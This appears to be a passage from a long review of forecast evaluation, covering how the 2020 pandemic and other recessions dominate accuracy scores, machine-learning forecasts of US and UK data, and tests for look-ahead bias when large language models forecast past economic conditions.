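From July 2020 the unmodified model did about as well as the SPF. It predicted output and industrial production accurately over the next year, although its unemployment forecasts in July were too pessimistic and, like the SPF, it missed the 2021 rise in inflation. Schorfheide and Song recommend leaving March to June 2020 out of the estimation and using all the data after that. When they tried Lenza and Primiceri's method in their own model, the central forecasts were similar, but the estimated multiplier shrank too slowly, which made the ranges for output so wide that Schorfheide and Song considered them unreasonable.

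This is weaker evidence against the wide ranges than it may seem. Schorfheide and Song had seventeen sets of forecasts and six rounds of the SPF, too few for summary scores, so they compared the forecasts with the outcomes on charts. All the forecasts also covered the same recovery, and if it happened to go smoothly, wide ranges would look excessive even if the risk in 2020 had been real. The narrow ranges also missed some outcomes. Unemployment fell faster than the 90% range from July 2020 allowed, and consumption in the second quarter of 2021 was above the range from December 2020.

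Giving a month a weight of one 4,900th has almost the same effect on the estimated coefficients as deleting it, so a forecaster who needs only a central forecast can simply delete the pandemic months. The two methods differ mainly in their forecast ranges, where the date of the forecast matters. A range that assumed a return to ordinary shocks was hard to defend in the summer of 2020 but much easier to defend a year later. *Pandemic Priors*, which describes a BVAR with a separate adjustment for each pandemic month, treats deletion as the extreme case. In its empirical test, the best setting discounted most, but not all, of the information from those months. Economists still use variants of Lenza and Primiceri's method. *Measuring the Euro Area Output Gap* (2025) adapts it to quarterly data and adds a common factor for the eight quarters of 2020 and 2021.

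Ng objects to the premise of both methods. She treats the pandemic as a new kind of shock from outside the economy rather than an unusually large economic one, so she uses hospital admissions, cases and deaths to remove its effects from each series before fitting the model. Her estimated responses to economic shocks were similar to those from before 2020, while the responses to a COVID shock were much larger but shorter-lived. That difference would explain why Schorfheide and Song's model predicted that the slump would last. However, Ng had only ten months of pandemic data from which to estimate the effects, and a forecaster using her approach would also have to predict the course of the pandemic.

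### Three quarters in the euro area

None of these methods changes the outcomes that economists score the forecasts against. *The Bewildering Effects of COVID-19 and Other Recessions on Forecast Accuracy Measurements* (Siliverstovs, 2021) shows how the outcomes of 2020 affect a score. In the first quarter of 2020, euro-area output fell about as much as in the worst quarter of the 2008–09 recession. It then fell by about 11.8% in the second quarter, to a level last seen in 2005, and rose by about 12.5% in the third.

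The test compares two forecasts of quarterly euro-area GDP growth from the start of 2006. The benchmark forecast is the average of all growth rates published so far. The other comes from a dynamic factor model that also uses industrial production, industrial orders, exports inside and outside the euro area, and a survey of economic sentiment. Siliverstovs made each forecast just after the quarter ended but before the GDP figure came out, so the model could use data from that quarter. The two bottom rows are reconstructed from his other figures.

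| | Factor model, MSE | Historical mean, MSE | Factor model's MSE relative to the mean's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expansions | 0.088 | 0.066 | 33% higher |
| Recessions, 2006–19 | 0.577 | 2.146 | 73% lower |
| Recessions, 2006 to 2020 Q3 | 9.030 | 24.482 | 63% lower |
| All quarters, 2006–19 | about 0.18 | about 0.47 | 61% lower |
| All quarters, 2006 to 2020 Q3 | about 2.2 | about 5.9 | 62% lower |

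Before the pandemic, the factor model appears 61% better overall even though it was worse in expansions. The averages imply that about 45 of the 56 quarters were expansions and 11 were recessions. The benchmark's squared errors add up to about 3 in the expansions (45 × 0.066) and about 24 in the recessions (11 × 2.146), so the recessions account for almost nine tenths of the total but only a fifth of the quarters.

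Adding the first three quarters of 2020 makes the score depend on even fewer observations. The sample now has 14 recession quarters, and the benchmark's squared errors in them add up to about 343 (14 × 24.482). Subtracting the 24 from earlier recessions leaves 319 for the three new quarters, out of a total of 346. Three of the 59 quarters therefore account for about 92% of the benchmark's squared error, and the share for the factor model is about the same.

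The overall result barely changes, going from 61% to about 62%, but this is little evidence that the pandemic confirmed the earlier finding. The second figure depends almost entirely on three quarters in 2020, and would have been nearly the same however accurate the model had been in the previous fourteen years. It also doesn't show how inaccurate both forecasts were in 2020. Over the three quarters, the factor model's RMSE was about 6.3 percentage points of quarterly growth and the benchmark's was about 10.3.

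Siliverstovs concludes that recessions create an illusion of superiority, and that without them nobody would consider the factor model. His figures support the second claim, but the first is too strong. In expansions, the factor model had an RMSE of 0.30 points and the mean 0.26, a difference that few users would notice. In the recessions before 2020, the model's RMSE was 0.76 points and the mean's was 1.46. On these figures, the factor model has the lower MSE if more than about one quarter in 72 falls in a recession, and recessions are far more common than that. The 61% average misleads someone who takes it to describe an ordinary quarter, but not someone who wants one model for all conditions and whose losses rise with the square of the error.

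### One quarter in the United States

A single quarter can also reverse a ranking. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York runs a nowcasting model that updates its estimate of US growth every week. Siliverstovs collected 21 weekly estimates for each quarter from the start of 2002 to the middle of 2020, running from 20 weeks before the first official GDP figure to the week of its release. The table shows how much higher or lower the model's MSE was than that of the historical mean.

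| Weeks before the first GDP figure | 65 expansion quarters | Adding the 7 quarters of 2007–09 | Adding the first 2 quarters of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 72% higher | 17% higher | 5% lower |
| 10 | 28% higher | 31% lower | 82% lower |
| 0 | 2% lower | 55% lower | 69% lower |

Without the second quarter of 2020, the evidence at 20 weeks favoured the historical mean, even with the financial crisis included. Adding that quarter put the model ahead, although the model's earliest estimates for it, in March 2020, did not point to a severe recession. The model won because squaring magnifies small differences between large errors. Suppose one forecast was for growth of 1% and the other for 3%. Growth turned out to be −31.7%, so the squared errors are 1,069 and 1,204. The difference of 135 is as large as the one between a perfect forecast and an error of more than eleven points. Neither forecast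 would have been useful to a central bank, but the 1% forecast gains a lead too large for decades of ordinary quarters to overturn.

Nowcasts normally become more accurate as more data arrive, and this model's did before 2020. With 2020 included, its MSE was lowest 7 to 12 weeks before the GDP figure was released and then rose. In late April and May, the model's estimate for the second quarter of 2020 was very close to the eventual figure, but it moved away as data on the reopening of the economy came in. Because the later data made the estimate worse in that one quarter, the full-sample scores are not evidence that later data are harmful in general.

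Crises also affect the choice of benchmark. Over the whole period, an autoregression had a lower MSE than the historical mean, which would normally make it the harder benchmark to beat. In expansions, however, its MSE was up to 20% higher than that of the historical mean. An economist who picks the benchmark with the better overall score therefore gets the weaker one for most of the period.

Siliverstovs uses a simple way to find such cases, which Ivo Welch and Amit Goyal introduced in 2008. For models A and B, keep a running total of the differences between their squared errors:

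$$C_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(e_{A,t}^2 - e_{B,t}^2\right) .$$

If B is usually more accurate, the total rises steadily. If the total stays flat for years and then jumps, the result depends on one or two quarters. The chart needs no more data than the MSE, and it would immediately show readers that the 20-week result came from a single quarter.

### The same pattern before 2020

Recessions had been deciding models' scores for decades before the pandemic. In *Forecasting Output*, Chauvet and Potter (2013) compared many types of model on US output growth from 1992 to 2011, using only the data available at the time of each forecast. Simple autoregressions were the most accurate in expansions. Growth was much harder to forecast in recessions, and most models did poorly. The most accurate model in recessions combined a dynamic factor with regime switching, and the Blue Chip consensus was about as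 accurate.

Siliverstovs and Wochner (2020), in *Recessions as Breadwinner for Forecasters*, extended the comparison from output alone to 216 US series, including prices, employment, interest rates and housing. For each series they compared an AR(4) with the same autoregression plus five common factors, over a test window from 1985 to mid-2018. The table shows the percentage of series for which adding the factors lowered the RMSE.

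| Horizon | Expansions | Recessions | Whole window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 38.9 | 62.0 | 49.5 |
| 2 quarters | 25.0 | 63.0 | 45.8 |
| 4 quarters | 24.5 | 69.4 | 47.7 |

The factors helped with most series in recessions and hurt with most in expansions, although the last column suggests that they make no difference on average. At every horizon, the full-window score also overstated the factor model's performance in expansions for at least two thirds of the individual series.

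Siliverstovs and Wochner replaced the most extreme observations before running the test, so a few outliers are unlikely to explain the result. The 216 series are good evidence that the pattern extends beyond output. They are much weaker evidence that it would hold in a fourth recession, because the window contains only three and the series tend to fall together.

Chauvet and Potter suggest using one model for normal times and another for recessions, but it is hard to know when to switch. An economist scoring past forecasts has the official recession dates, but forecasters at the time did not. Switching between models therefore helps less in practice than their separate scores would imply, and how much less depends on how quickly a forecaster can recognise a recession.

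### Density forecasts and the log score

The pandemic can dominate the scores of density forecasts even more. *Stochastic Volatility-in-mean VARs with Time-Varying Skewness* (Ferreira, Mumtaz and Skoblar, 2025) compares a BVAR of output, inflation and a corporate bond spread with two simpler versions. The full model lets the volatility and skewness (lopsidedness) of the shocks change over time and affect the three variables. In one simpler version, volatility and skewness still change but don't affect the variables. In the other, volatility affects them but the shocks are never skewed.

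Their main score is a log score that gives extra weight to outcomes in both tails of the distribution. They report its total for the forecasts made since 1975 and for named periods, including the pandemic from January 2020 to June 2021. The table shows the full model's lead for US output, averaged over horizons of one to eight quarters. The last column is the difference between the other two.

| Compared with | Whole test window | Pandemic | All other quarters |
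|---|---|---|---|
| Version with no effect on the variables | +1,085.0 | +1,108.2 | −23.2 |
| Version without skewness | −4,577.3 | −4,530.3 | −47.0 |

The full model's gain over the first version was larger in the pandemic alone than over the whole window, so it did worse than the first version over the other quarters combined. Its much bigger loss to the version without skewness also came almost entirely from the pandemic. Both full-window differences are large, but neither is statistically significant at the 10% level because so few quarters produced them. The discussion of the US results highlights the gain of 1,108.2 but not the loss of 4,530.3 in the same quarters.

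Differences this large arise because the log score heavily penalizes outcomes far from the forecast. If a forecast has a normal distribution, an outcome $z$ standard deviations from the centre scores $z^2/2$ points lower than one at the centre. If growth comes in ten percentage points below the forecast, a model that stated a standard deviation of 1 loses 50 points, and one that stated 0.5 loses 200. In ordinary quarters the narrower distribution might have scored slightly better. In 2020 the score depended mainly on how much probability each model had left, possibly by accident, for extreme outcomes.

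Ferreira and colleagues also report the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the gap between the forecast distribution and the outcome. Lower scores are better. For a single-number forecast, the CRPS equals the absolute error, so it penalises extreme surprises less than the log score does. For the same pandemic forecasts, the full model's tail-weighted CRPS was about 4% worse than that of the version it had beaten by 1,108 points on the log score.

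Reporting scores by period also shows which findings do not depend on the pandemic. For US inflation, the full model led the version with no effect on the variables by 77.9 points, of which 1.5 came from the pandemic and 69.0 from 1975–84. High inflation therefore determined that score much as the pandemic determined the score for output. For UK output, the full model led by 490.0 points, of which 287.0 came from the pandemic and 171.2 from 2007–12.

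### What an evaluator can do with 2020

The simplest option is to leave 2020 out of the score, as Carriero and colleagues did with the first half of the year. Schorfheide and Song think forecasts made after the pandemic's first few months are a better guide to future accuracy, because those months were so unusual. Excluding them is reasonable if the aim is to judge how a model will perform in fairly normal conditions, and if the pandemic was as unpredictable as Chung's test suggests. But the exclusion hides how the model behaves when conditions are very different from the data it was fitted to, including whether it recovers quickly or keeps predicting disaster, as Schorfheide and Song's model did in May 2020.

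Excluding 2020 does not remove the underlying problem either. In the euro-area test, eleven recession quarters still account for almost nine tenths of the benchmark's squared error when the window ends in 2019. An evaluator who drops 2020 because it decides the result would have to explain why 2008–09 should be allowed to decide it instead.

Economists also don't agree on when the pandemic period ends. Carriero and colleagues leave out January to June 2020, Schorfheide and Song leave March to June out of the estimation, and Ferreira and colleagues' pandemic period runs to June 2021. *Measuring the Euro Area Output Gap* gives special treatment to all of 2020 and 2021. Because several choices are defensible, an economist can try them all and report the one that makes the model look best. Fixing the dates before seeing the scores would prevent this.

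Siliverstovs recommends reporting expansions and recessions separately. This keeps all the evidence and lets readers apply their own view of how often crises occur. Reporting 2020 on its own line would also keep it from dominating the score for recessions. But separate scores do not give an overall ranking, so a reader who has to choose one model must still decide how much weight each period deserves. The score for 2020 alone rests on two or three quarters, too few for a meaningful test of whether a difference between models was luck. Scoring recessions on their own can also reward a forecaster who always predicts one.

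The third option is a score that gives less weight to large errors, such as the average absolute error. In the euro-area test, the benchmark's absolute errors in the first three quarters of 2020 add up to about 28 points. The errors in the other 56 quarters can add up to no more than about 28, given their MSEs, so those three quarters would still account for about half of the total or more. The median error would solve that problem, but because only 14 of the 59 quarters were in recessions, it would mostly describe expansions and might not reflect the crises at all.

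Changing the score also changes which forecast is best. Suppose there is a 90% chance that growth will be 2% and a 10% chance of −8%. The mean, 1%, minimizes expected squared error, and the risk of a collapse pulls it down somewhat. Expected absolute error is lowest at the median, 2%, which would stay the same even if the possible collapse were twice as deep. An evaluator who switches to absolute errors to keep 2020 from dominating the score will therefore tend to prefer models whose central forecasts don't reflect unlikely disasters.

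## Machine-learning forecasters before and after the pandemic

Most of the models scored on the pandemic so far have been linear. They assume that a given fall in orders or credit lowers output by the same amount in a boom as in a slump. Machine-learning methods can learn that the effect differs, which should help most in a crisis. The pandemic was an early test of this idea, and the years after it were a second. In the second test, many methods that had done well over a period that included 2008 were less accurate than a simple autoregression.

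### An early test in 2020

Goulet Coulombe, Marcellino and Stevanović (2021), in *Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?*, forecast twelve UK indicators one to three months ahead, from January 2008 to the autumn of 2020. They refitted their models every month to 112 UK and 19 US series, with data starting in 1998.

Some of the models could not have forecast the falls of spring 2020, whatever predictors they used. A random forest's forecast is an average of past outcomes, so it can't lie outside their range. If hours worked have never fallen by more than 3% in a month, a forest can't forecast a 10% fall. Ordinary boosted trees have the same limit. A variant called the macroeconomic random forest fits a small linear regression within each group of similar months, so its forecasts can lie outside the range of past outcomes.

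This mattered for hours worked, which fell and recovered by unprecedented amounts. Over 2011–2020, four versions of the macroeconomic forest had MSEs 22% to 31% below the autoregression's one month ahead, while the other nonlinear models did worse than the autoregression. Three months ahead, however, the same four versions had MSEs 42% to 370% above the autoregression's, possibly because a model that can forecast extreme values can also forecast ones that never happen.

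Other models generalised too much from the only recession in their fitting data, that of 2008–09, when output and house prices fell together. When output collapsed in 2020, most of the models that used many predictors therefore forecast a similar fall in the housing component of the retail price index, but that component barely declined. Many of the linear ones had mean squared errors more than ten times the autoregression's. The only two models that beat the autoregression were macroeconomic forests that relied mainly on past values of the housing series. Linear models also forecast a collapse in employment that did not happen.

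Goulet Coulombe and colleagues warn that the pandemic period was short. They also chose the models for their main comparison partly by their performance in 2020, which a forecaster could not have known beforehand. For hours worked, the best model up to 2019 was a neural network, but it failed badly when the pandemic began.

Forecasts of China's growth deteriorated in a similar way. In *Machine Learning for Economic Forecasting* (2024), the machine-learning models had a median RMSE of 0.53 points in 1997–98 and 0.36 in 2008–10, and they captured the turning points in both periods. In 2020–22 the models were less accurate, especially at turning points, although they were trained on more variables. Expert forecasters did considerably better.

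### Two windows of US data

Two May 2026 studies by Goulet Coulombe, *LGB+* and *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting*, compare a much wider range of forecasts before and after the pandemic. Both cover US inflation, GDP growth, unemployment and housing starts, and *LGB+* adds industrial production and the term spread. The forecast horizons are one, two and four quarters. The forecasts include those from linear regressions, tree-based methods, neural networks, the pretrained model TabPFN and the SPF, with an AR(4) as the benchmark.

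The first window runs from the second quarter of 2007 to the end of 2019, or 51 quarters. The second starts in 2021 for inflation, housing starts and the term spread, and in 2022 for the other variables, because growth rates just after the pandemic were still distorted. It ends in early 2025. Goulet Coulombe left 2020 out of both windows and refitted the models every two years. He also delayed 37 slowly published series by a quarter, so that the models used only quarters for which figures had already been published. The figures still include later revisions, so the models may have had slightly better data than the SPF's respondents.

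The table gives RMSEs one quarter ahead relative to the autoregression's, from *LGB+*. Figures below one beat the benchmark.

| | Unemployment, 2007–19 | Unemployment, 2022–25 | GDP, 2007–19 | GDP, 2022–25 | Inflation, 2007–19 | Inflation, 2021–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.86 | 1.43 | 0.93 | 1.06 | 0.96 | 1.18 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.86 | 1.51 | 1.02 | 1.40 | 1.06 | 1.58 |
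| LGB+ | 0.67 | 1.39 | 0.91 | 1.07 | 0.90 | 1.03 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 1.29 | 3.11 | 0.84 | 1.11 | 1.03 | 0.94 |
| Neural network | 0.94 | 1.41 | 0.89 | 1.14 | 0.99 | 1.29 |
| TabPFN | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.16 |
| SPF | 1.07 | 1.15 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 0.86 | 1.59 |

The best result in the first window was for unemployment, where LGB+ had an RMSE 33% below the autoregression's. LGB+ is a form of gradient boosting. At each step it fits both a small tree and a straight-line relation with a single predictor, tests them on data held back from that step, and keeps the better one. Trees can only approximate a straight line with a series of flat segments, which wastes data when there are just 250 quarters to learn from. Some of the most useful relations for unemployment are close to straight lines, such as the one with new claims for unemployment benefits, which come before measured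 unemployment almost mechanically.

Even this lead fell just short of statistical significance, with a Diebold-Mariano statistic of 1.86 against the usual threshold of 1.96. The random forest's smaller lead of 14% was significant, with a statistic of 2.53, because its gains were steadier.

The rankings changed after 2022. Seven of ten forecasts of unemployment one quarter ahead beat the autoregression in the first window, but only TabPFN did in the second. For GDP, the number fell from eight to one, a ridge regression. The autoregression's unemployment forecasts became very inaccurate, so the ratios of the other models' errors to its errors are useful only for ranking those models.

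GDP forecasts four quarters ahead are an apparent exception to this pattern. Nearly every method easily beat the autoregression after 2022, and kernel ridge regression had an RMSE 33% lower. Its average absolute error was only 2% lower, though, so most of its lead came from a few quarters in which the autoregression missed badly. The pandemic probably caused those misses, because a four-quarter-ahead forecast for early 2022 started from growth rates that included the collapse and rebound of mid-2020. Goulet Coulombe excluded those 2020 quarters from the score, but they were still among the benchmark's inputs.

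The results for TabPFN, a pretrained model, are also uncertain. For unemployment four quarters ahead, *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* reports an RMSE ratio of 0.77 after 2022, clearly better than the benchmark, while *LGB+* reports 1.08, slightly worse than the benchmark. The two papers report the same figures for the other models.

### The recession that did not come

The Federal Reserve raised interest rates quickly in 2022, and mortgage rates roughly doubled in less than a year. Steep rate rises had often come before recessions in the data since 1961. According to Goulet Coulombe, every method in the test except the Survey of Professional Forecasters signalled a recession that did not occur.

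Many machine-learning forecasts are equivalent to a weighted average of past outcomes,

$$\hat y = \sum_i w_i\,y_i ,$$

where $y_i$ is the outcome in past quarter $i$ and $w_i$ is larger when conditions in that quarter resemble those of today. Suppose conditions in 2022 resemble both past recessions and ordinary quarters. If the recession quarters get 30% of the weight and unemployment rose by an average of one point in them, while it fell by 0.1 points in the rest, the model forecasts a rise of 0.23 points. It has no way to tell that the resemblance is superficial unless some earlier quarter in the data showed the same signs without a recession.

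To find which predictors had misled the models, Goulet Coulombe shuffled the values of one predictor at a time across quarters, recomputed the forecasts and measured the change in accuracy:

$$\text{Importance} = 100 \times \frac{\text{MSE}_{\text{shuffled}} - \text{MSE}}{\text{MSE}} .$$

If shuffling a predictor's values raises the mean squared error by 20%, the predictor's importance is 20. A negative importance means the forecasts were more accurate with the values shuffled than in their original order.

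Several predictors had negative importance after 2022, meaning that they made forecasts worse. For industrial production, they included the output of nondurable materials such as paper and chemicals, which had contracted sharply before earlier recessions. A version of LGB+ that alternates between trees and linear functions beat the autoregression by 12% in the first window, but its RMSE was 69% higher than the autoregression's in the second. For unemployment two quarters ahead, many of the predictors made forecasts worse, and LGB+ went from 29% better than the benchmark to 69% worse. Ordinary gradient boosting had an RMSE nearly three times the benchmark's. One quarter ahead, ordinary gradient boosting forecast a large jump in unemployment that did not happen, while LGB+ forecast a smaller one.

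Goulet Coulombe attributes the false signal from materials production to the unusual state of supply chains after the pandemic. That is plausible, but the shuffling test can only identify which predictors caused a model's errors, not why their relation to the economy had changed.

Housing was the exception, because higher interest rates did slow homebuilding. The alternating version of LGB+ matched the autoregression before the pandemic and beat it by 17% after 2021. Building permits, its best predictor in the first window, now made its forecasts worse, and the useful signals came from business inventories, job vacancies and corporate bond yields.

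The weights behind individual forecasts show which past episodes the model used. For housing starts in the third quarter of 2022, the model gave the most weight to the preceding year and then to 1981, when mortgage rates approached 18%. It gave almost none to the housing collapse of 2007–08. It makes economic sense that the early 1980s were a better guide than the more recent crisis, since high borrowing costs caused the slowdown of 2022, while bad loans caused the 2007–08 collapse.

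The same method shows that the model's forecast for the second quarter of 2009 gave the most weight to the year up to March 2009. The model forecast that unemployment would rise by 0.98 points, and the actual rise was 1.03. Because it had already been trained on data from the worst part of the crisis, this accuracy shows that it could follow a recession under way, but is little evidence of whether it could have predicted one.

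LGB+ forecast unemployment well in the test window that includes 2008, so an economist choosing a model at the end of 2019 would have had good reason to pick it. In the next unusual period, however, it did worse than an autoregression. Part of the reason is that the main danger in 2008 was missing a recession, whereas after 2022 it was forecasting one that never came. A model that reacts strongly to warning signs will tend to do well in the first case and badly in the second.

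The SPF avoided the false recession. In Goulet Coulombe's results, its RMSE for GDP after 2022 was 20% above the autoregression's one quarter ahead and 31% above it two quarters ahead. This does not fit his description of the SPF's record as solid in both windows for everything except inflation. For unemployment four quarters ahead, its RMSE was about half the autoregression's.

### The inflation surge of 2021–22

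The surge in prices is the first test period since the early 1980s in which inflation was the unusual event, and it reversed several forecast rankings. From 2007 to 2019, the SPF had the lowest RMSE for inflation at all three horizons. From 2021, its RMSE one quarter ahead was the highest of eleven forecasts, 59% above the autoregression's, and four quarters ahead it only matched the autoregression.

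The autoregression did well because Goulet Coulombe had fitted it to data going back to 1961. High inflation tended to last in the 1970s, so the fitted equation predicted that it would last again. With a rolling window of twenty years, the autoregression would have been fitted only to decades of low and stable inflation and would probably have been much easier to beat. The choice between an expanding and a rolling window could therefore have decided which models passed this test.

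Kernel ridge regression was the most accurate method in the surge. Its RMSE was lower than the autoregression's by 6% one quarter ahead, 30% two quarters ahead and 24% four quarters ahead, but none of its improvements over the autoregression after 2021 was statistically significant. In the first window its accuracy had been unremarkable, and slightly worse than the autoregression's one quarter ahead.

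*Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* gives more attention to the Hemisphere Neural Network (HNN), which has separate parts for long-run expectations, short-run expectations, spare capacity in the economy and commodity prices. The paper calls HNN the only model with a positive average gain over the benchmark after 2021, but its own results show a larger gain for kernel ridge regression. HNN did well only at short horizons. Four quarters ahead, its RMSE was 16% below the autoregression's before the pandemic and 24% above it afterward.

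Goulet Coulombe developed both HNN and LGB+, and he wrote about the surge after it had ended, so hindsight may have influenced his choice of models and predictors. The SPF forecasts are the only ones in these comparisons that were published at the time. The surge is also a single rise and fall in inflation, so the 17 quarters in this window provide far less evidence than 17 independent observations would.

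### Measuring reliability

Two models can have the same average accuracy when one is slightly better than the benchmark in most quarters and the other is usually worse but far ahead once. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* separates such cases with measures that investors use to judge a fund. The starting point is the benchmark's squared error minus the model's in each quarter, the same difference that the Diebold-Mariano test uses. This gain, $r_t$, is positive when the model was more accurate. With $\bar r$ for the average gain and $s_r$ for the standard deviation of the gains, two of the measures are

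$$\text{Sharpe} = \frac{\bar r}{s_r}, \qquad \text{Sortino} = \frac{\bar r}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \min(r_t, 0)^2}} .$$

The Sharpe ratio treats all variation in the gains as risk, including unusually large successes. The Sortino ratio counts only quarters in which the model lost to the benchmark as risk. Maximum drawdown is the largest fall in the running total of gains from an earlier peak, which is the worst stretch a user of the model would have gone through.

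Here are three invented models with the same average gain over eight quarters. The sixth quarter is a crisis.

| | Gains in quarters 1 to 8 | Average gain | Sharpe | Sortino | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2, 1, 2, 1, −1, 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.94 | 2.83 | 1 |
| Model B | 0, 1, 0, −3, −3, 12, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Model C | −0.1, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1, 8.7, −0.1, −0.1 | 1 | 0.32 | 10.69 | 0.5 |

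The squares of Model B's two losses of 3 add up to 18. Dividing by eight quarters gives 2.25, whose square root is 1.5, so the Sortino ratio is 1/1.5, or 0.67. The running total of its gains reaches 1 in the second quarter and falls to −5 by the fifth, a drawdown of 6. A and B would tie on MSE, although most users would prefer A.

Model C shows a weakness of the Sortino ratio. It does worse than the benchmark in seven quarters out of eight, and its whole average gain comes from the crisis, yet it has by far the highest Sortino ratio because its losses are tiny. The ratio reflects how large a model's losses are but not whether a single quarter produced its gain, which the Sharpe ratio or a chart of the running total would make clear.

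In the first window, the ranking for GDP growth one quarter ahead depends on the measure used. The average gains below are shares of the benchmark's MSE, so 0.21 means an MSE 21% lower than the benchmark's.

| | Average gain | Sortino ratio | Diebold-Mariano statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.21 | 1.09 | 0.95 |
| SPF | 0.19 | 1.80 | 1.56 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.29 | 2.85 | 1.41 |

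The neural network was slightly more accurate than the SPF on average but had worse losses when it did worse than the benchmark. Kernel ridge regression did best on both counts. None of the three was significantly better than the autoregression, even with 51 quarters of data. Judging from the Diebold-Mariano statistics, the published ratios seem to be about twice what the quarterly formulas would give, as they would be if they had been converted to annual terms. They can be compared with one another, but not directly with the invented example.

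The study concludes that the SPF is hard to beat because it rarely fails badly. This is largely right for GDP from 2007 to 2019, when the SPF had the highest Sortino ratio at two and four quarters ahead. But the autoregression beat it on unemployment one quarter ahead in the same years, and its inflation forecasts after 2021 failed badly by any of these measures.

A model with accurate point forecasts can still give unreliable probabilities. Another comparison in the study averages results over five variables, two horizons and two windows. HNN and a tree-based method called BART had RMSEs 11.8% and 10.6% below the benchmark's. On the log score, however, HNN improved on its benchmark by 17.1% while BART was 47.7% worse, because BART sometimes gave the actual outcome very little probability. Percentage differences in log scores are only a rough guide because the score depends on the variable's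 units. The second window contains all of the first, so the comparison counts many quarters twice.

The Sortino ratios from the first window did not predict those from the second well. For unemployment one quarter ahead, LGB+ had a ratio of 7.73 before the pandemic and −0.59 after 2022. For GDP, the ratios of all three forecasts in the table above went from positive to negative. Goulet Coulombe treats the later ratios as suggestive, because they rest on only 13 to 17 quarters. Successive forecasts overlap at longer horizons, so the ratios there rest on even less evidence.

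## Pretrained models tested on crises they may have seen in training

An economist can fit a random forest to data ending in 2007 and see how well it would have forecast 2008. This isn't possible with an ordinary large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, because its developers train it on text that runs almost up to its release and then fix its coefficients. A model asked today for a forecast as of November 2008 has already been trained on text about the recession, the bank rescues and the recovery. A good answer may come from memory, in which case the test doesn't measure forecasting ability. Pretrained models of numerical series have the same problem when their training data include the series used in the test.

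### What a model can know too early

The most obvious problem is that the model may simply recall the outcome. A model whose training text describes the collapse of US output in late 2008 can "forecast" that collapse without having learned anything about how credit affects the economy.

Knowledge of the surrounding events is harder to judge. Forecasters in November 2008 knew that Lehman had failed, so a model that uses this fact has no unfair advantage over them. But the test is meant to estimate how well the model will forecast in future. Its training data will end before the next crisis, so its only information about current events will be what the user supplies. A test on 2008 therefore gives the model more information about events than it will have then. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, call this context bias. Letting the model search the web may reduce the bias, but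 the search can miss events or introduce errors.

Revised data are a third source of hindsight. The fall in output in the first quarter of 2008 appeared only in later revisions, so a model trained on later articles may have learned of a decline that forecasters at the time could not see in the data. Eliseev and Seleznev cite research in which language models returned a mixture of early and revised figures when asked for past GDP growth.

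### The fake date tests

Researchers often try to prevent look-ahead bias by telling the model to ignore everything after a given date. Eliseev and Seleznev of the Bank of Russia devised a way to check whether this instruction works.

In their example, one prompt gives the date as May 15, 2005, along with the Fed's interest rate (3.0%) and the latest US GDP growth (3.6%) and inflation (3.5%). The model must forecast the interest rate a year ahead using no knowledge of the world after May 15, 2002, apart from these figures. A second prompt has the same figures and cutoff but gives the date as February 15, 2030. If the model follows the cutoff, it can't use its training data about 2005, so changing the date to 2030 should not affect its forecast. If the forecasts differ, the model has probably used information about 2005 from its training data.

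A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so they collected 100 forecasts from each version and compared the two distributions. They did this for 80 dates between May 2005 and February 2025, for interest rates, inflation and GDP growth. They tested three openly available models from 2025, Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1, and all three failed on every variable.

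With 80 dates, some differences will occur by chance, so the test multiplies the smallest p-value by 80. November 2008 alone was enough to fail all three models on all three variables, with a corrected p-value of at most 0.00008. Because one clear difference is enough to fail a model, a failure by itself is little guide to the size of the problem. The pattern over time is more informative, with especially noticeable gaps between the two sets of forecasts around 2007–09 and 2020.

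For November 2008, the prompts gave growth of 0.8%, inflation of 3.7% and an interest rate of 1%. With the real date, the models mostly interpreted these figures as the start of a recession and gave lower forecasts for all three variables. With the date set to 2030, they treated inflation as the greater risk. Kimi-K2 mentioned financial stress and the Fed's rate cuts, although its cutoff was November 2005. DeepSeek's explanations often seemed to rest only on the supplied figures, yet its conclusion changed when only the date was different, so a researcher who reads only the explanations could miss the leak.

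These examples show that the models ignored the cutoff, but not that they recalled how the recession turned out. Financial stress was public knowledge by November 2008. Eliseev and Seleznev rarely found direct references to anything after the forecast date in the answers they read for November 2008 and May 2021.

The second test moves the cutoff up to the forecast date, where most researchers would set it. All three models failed this test too, although it cannot separate recall of outcomes from knowledge of surrounding events. One answer does show recall directly. When Qwen3 was given data up to August 2008 and prompted to forecast inflation a year ahead, its answer mentioned the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009, which had only just begun in August 2008.

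The stated year itself might also change a model's forecasts. To check this, Eliseev and Seleznev set the cutoff at August 2025 and moved the stated date forward as far as 2035. The forecasts varied somewhat, and some of Qwen3's growth forecasts changed with the season, but the variation was usually much smaller than the gap between forecasts made with real and fake dates. A model could pass the tests and still be biased, since hindsight could affect both sets of forecasts equally. The tests also don't show how much hindsight improved accuracy, because they compare forecasts with one another and not with outcomes.

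### Recall before and after the training cutoff

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, present a method for linking a model's recall to its accuracy. They ask the model whether a named company's share price rose or fell on a given date, and tell it to answer "up", "down" or "unknown". The question contains no news or financial data, so a confident answer must come from training. They add the probabilities the model assigns to "up" and "down" and call the sum lookahead propensity. It is close to one when the model chooses a direction and close to zero when it answers "unknown".

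The study used Llama-3.3-70B, whose training data end in December 2023. Average lookahead propensity was well above zero through 2023 and then fell almost to zero. It never reached 0.0001 in 7,806 questions about 2024. By contrast, the model gave a probability of 0.9999 that Kodak's shares rose on July 29, 2020. The shares more than quadrupled at one point that day, after news of a government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs.

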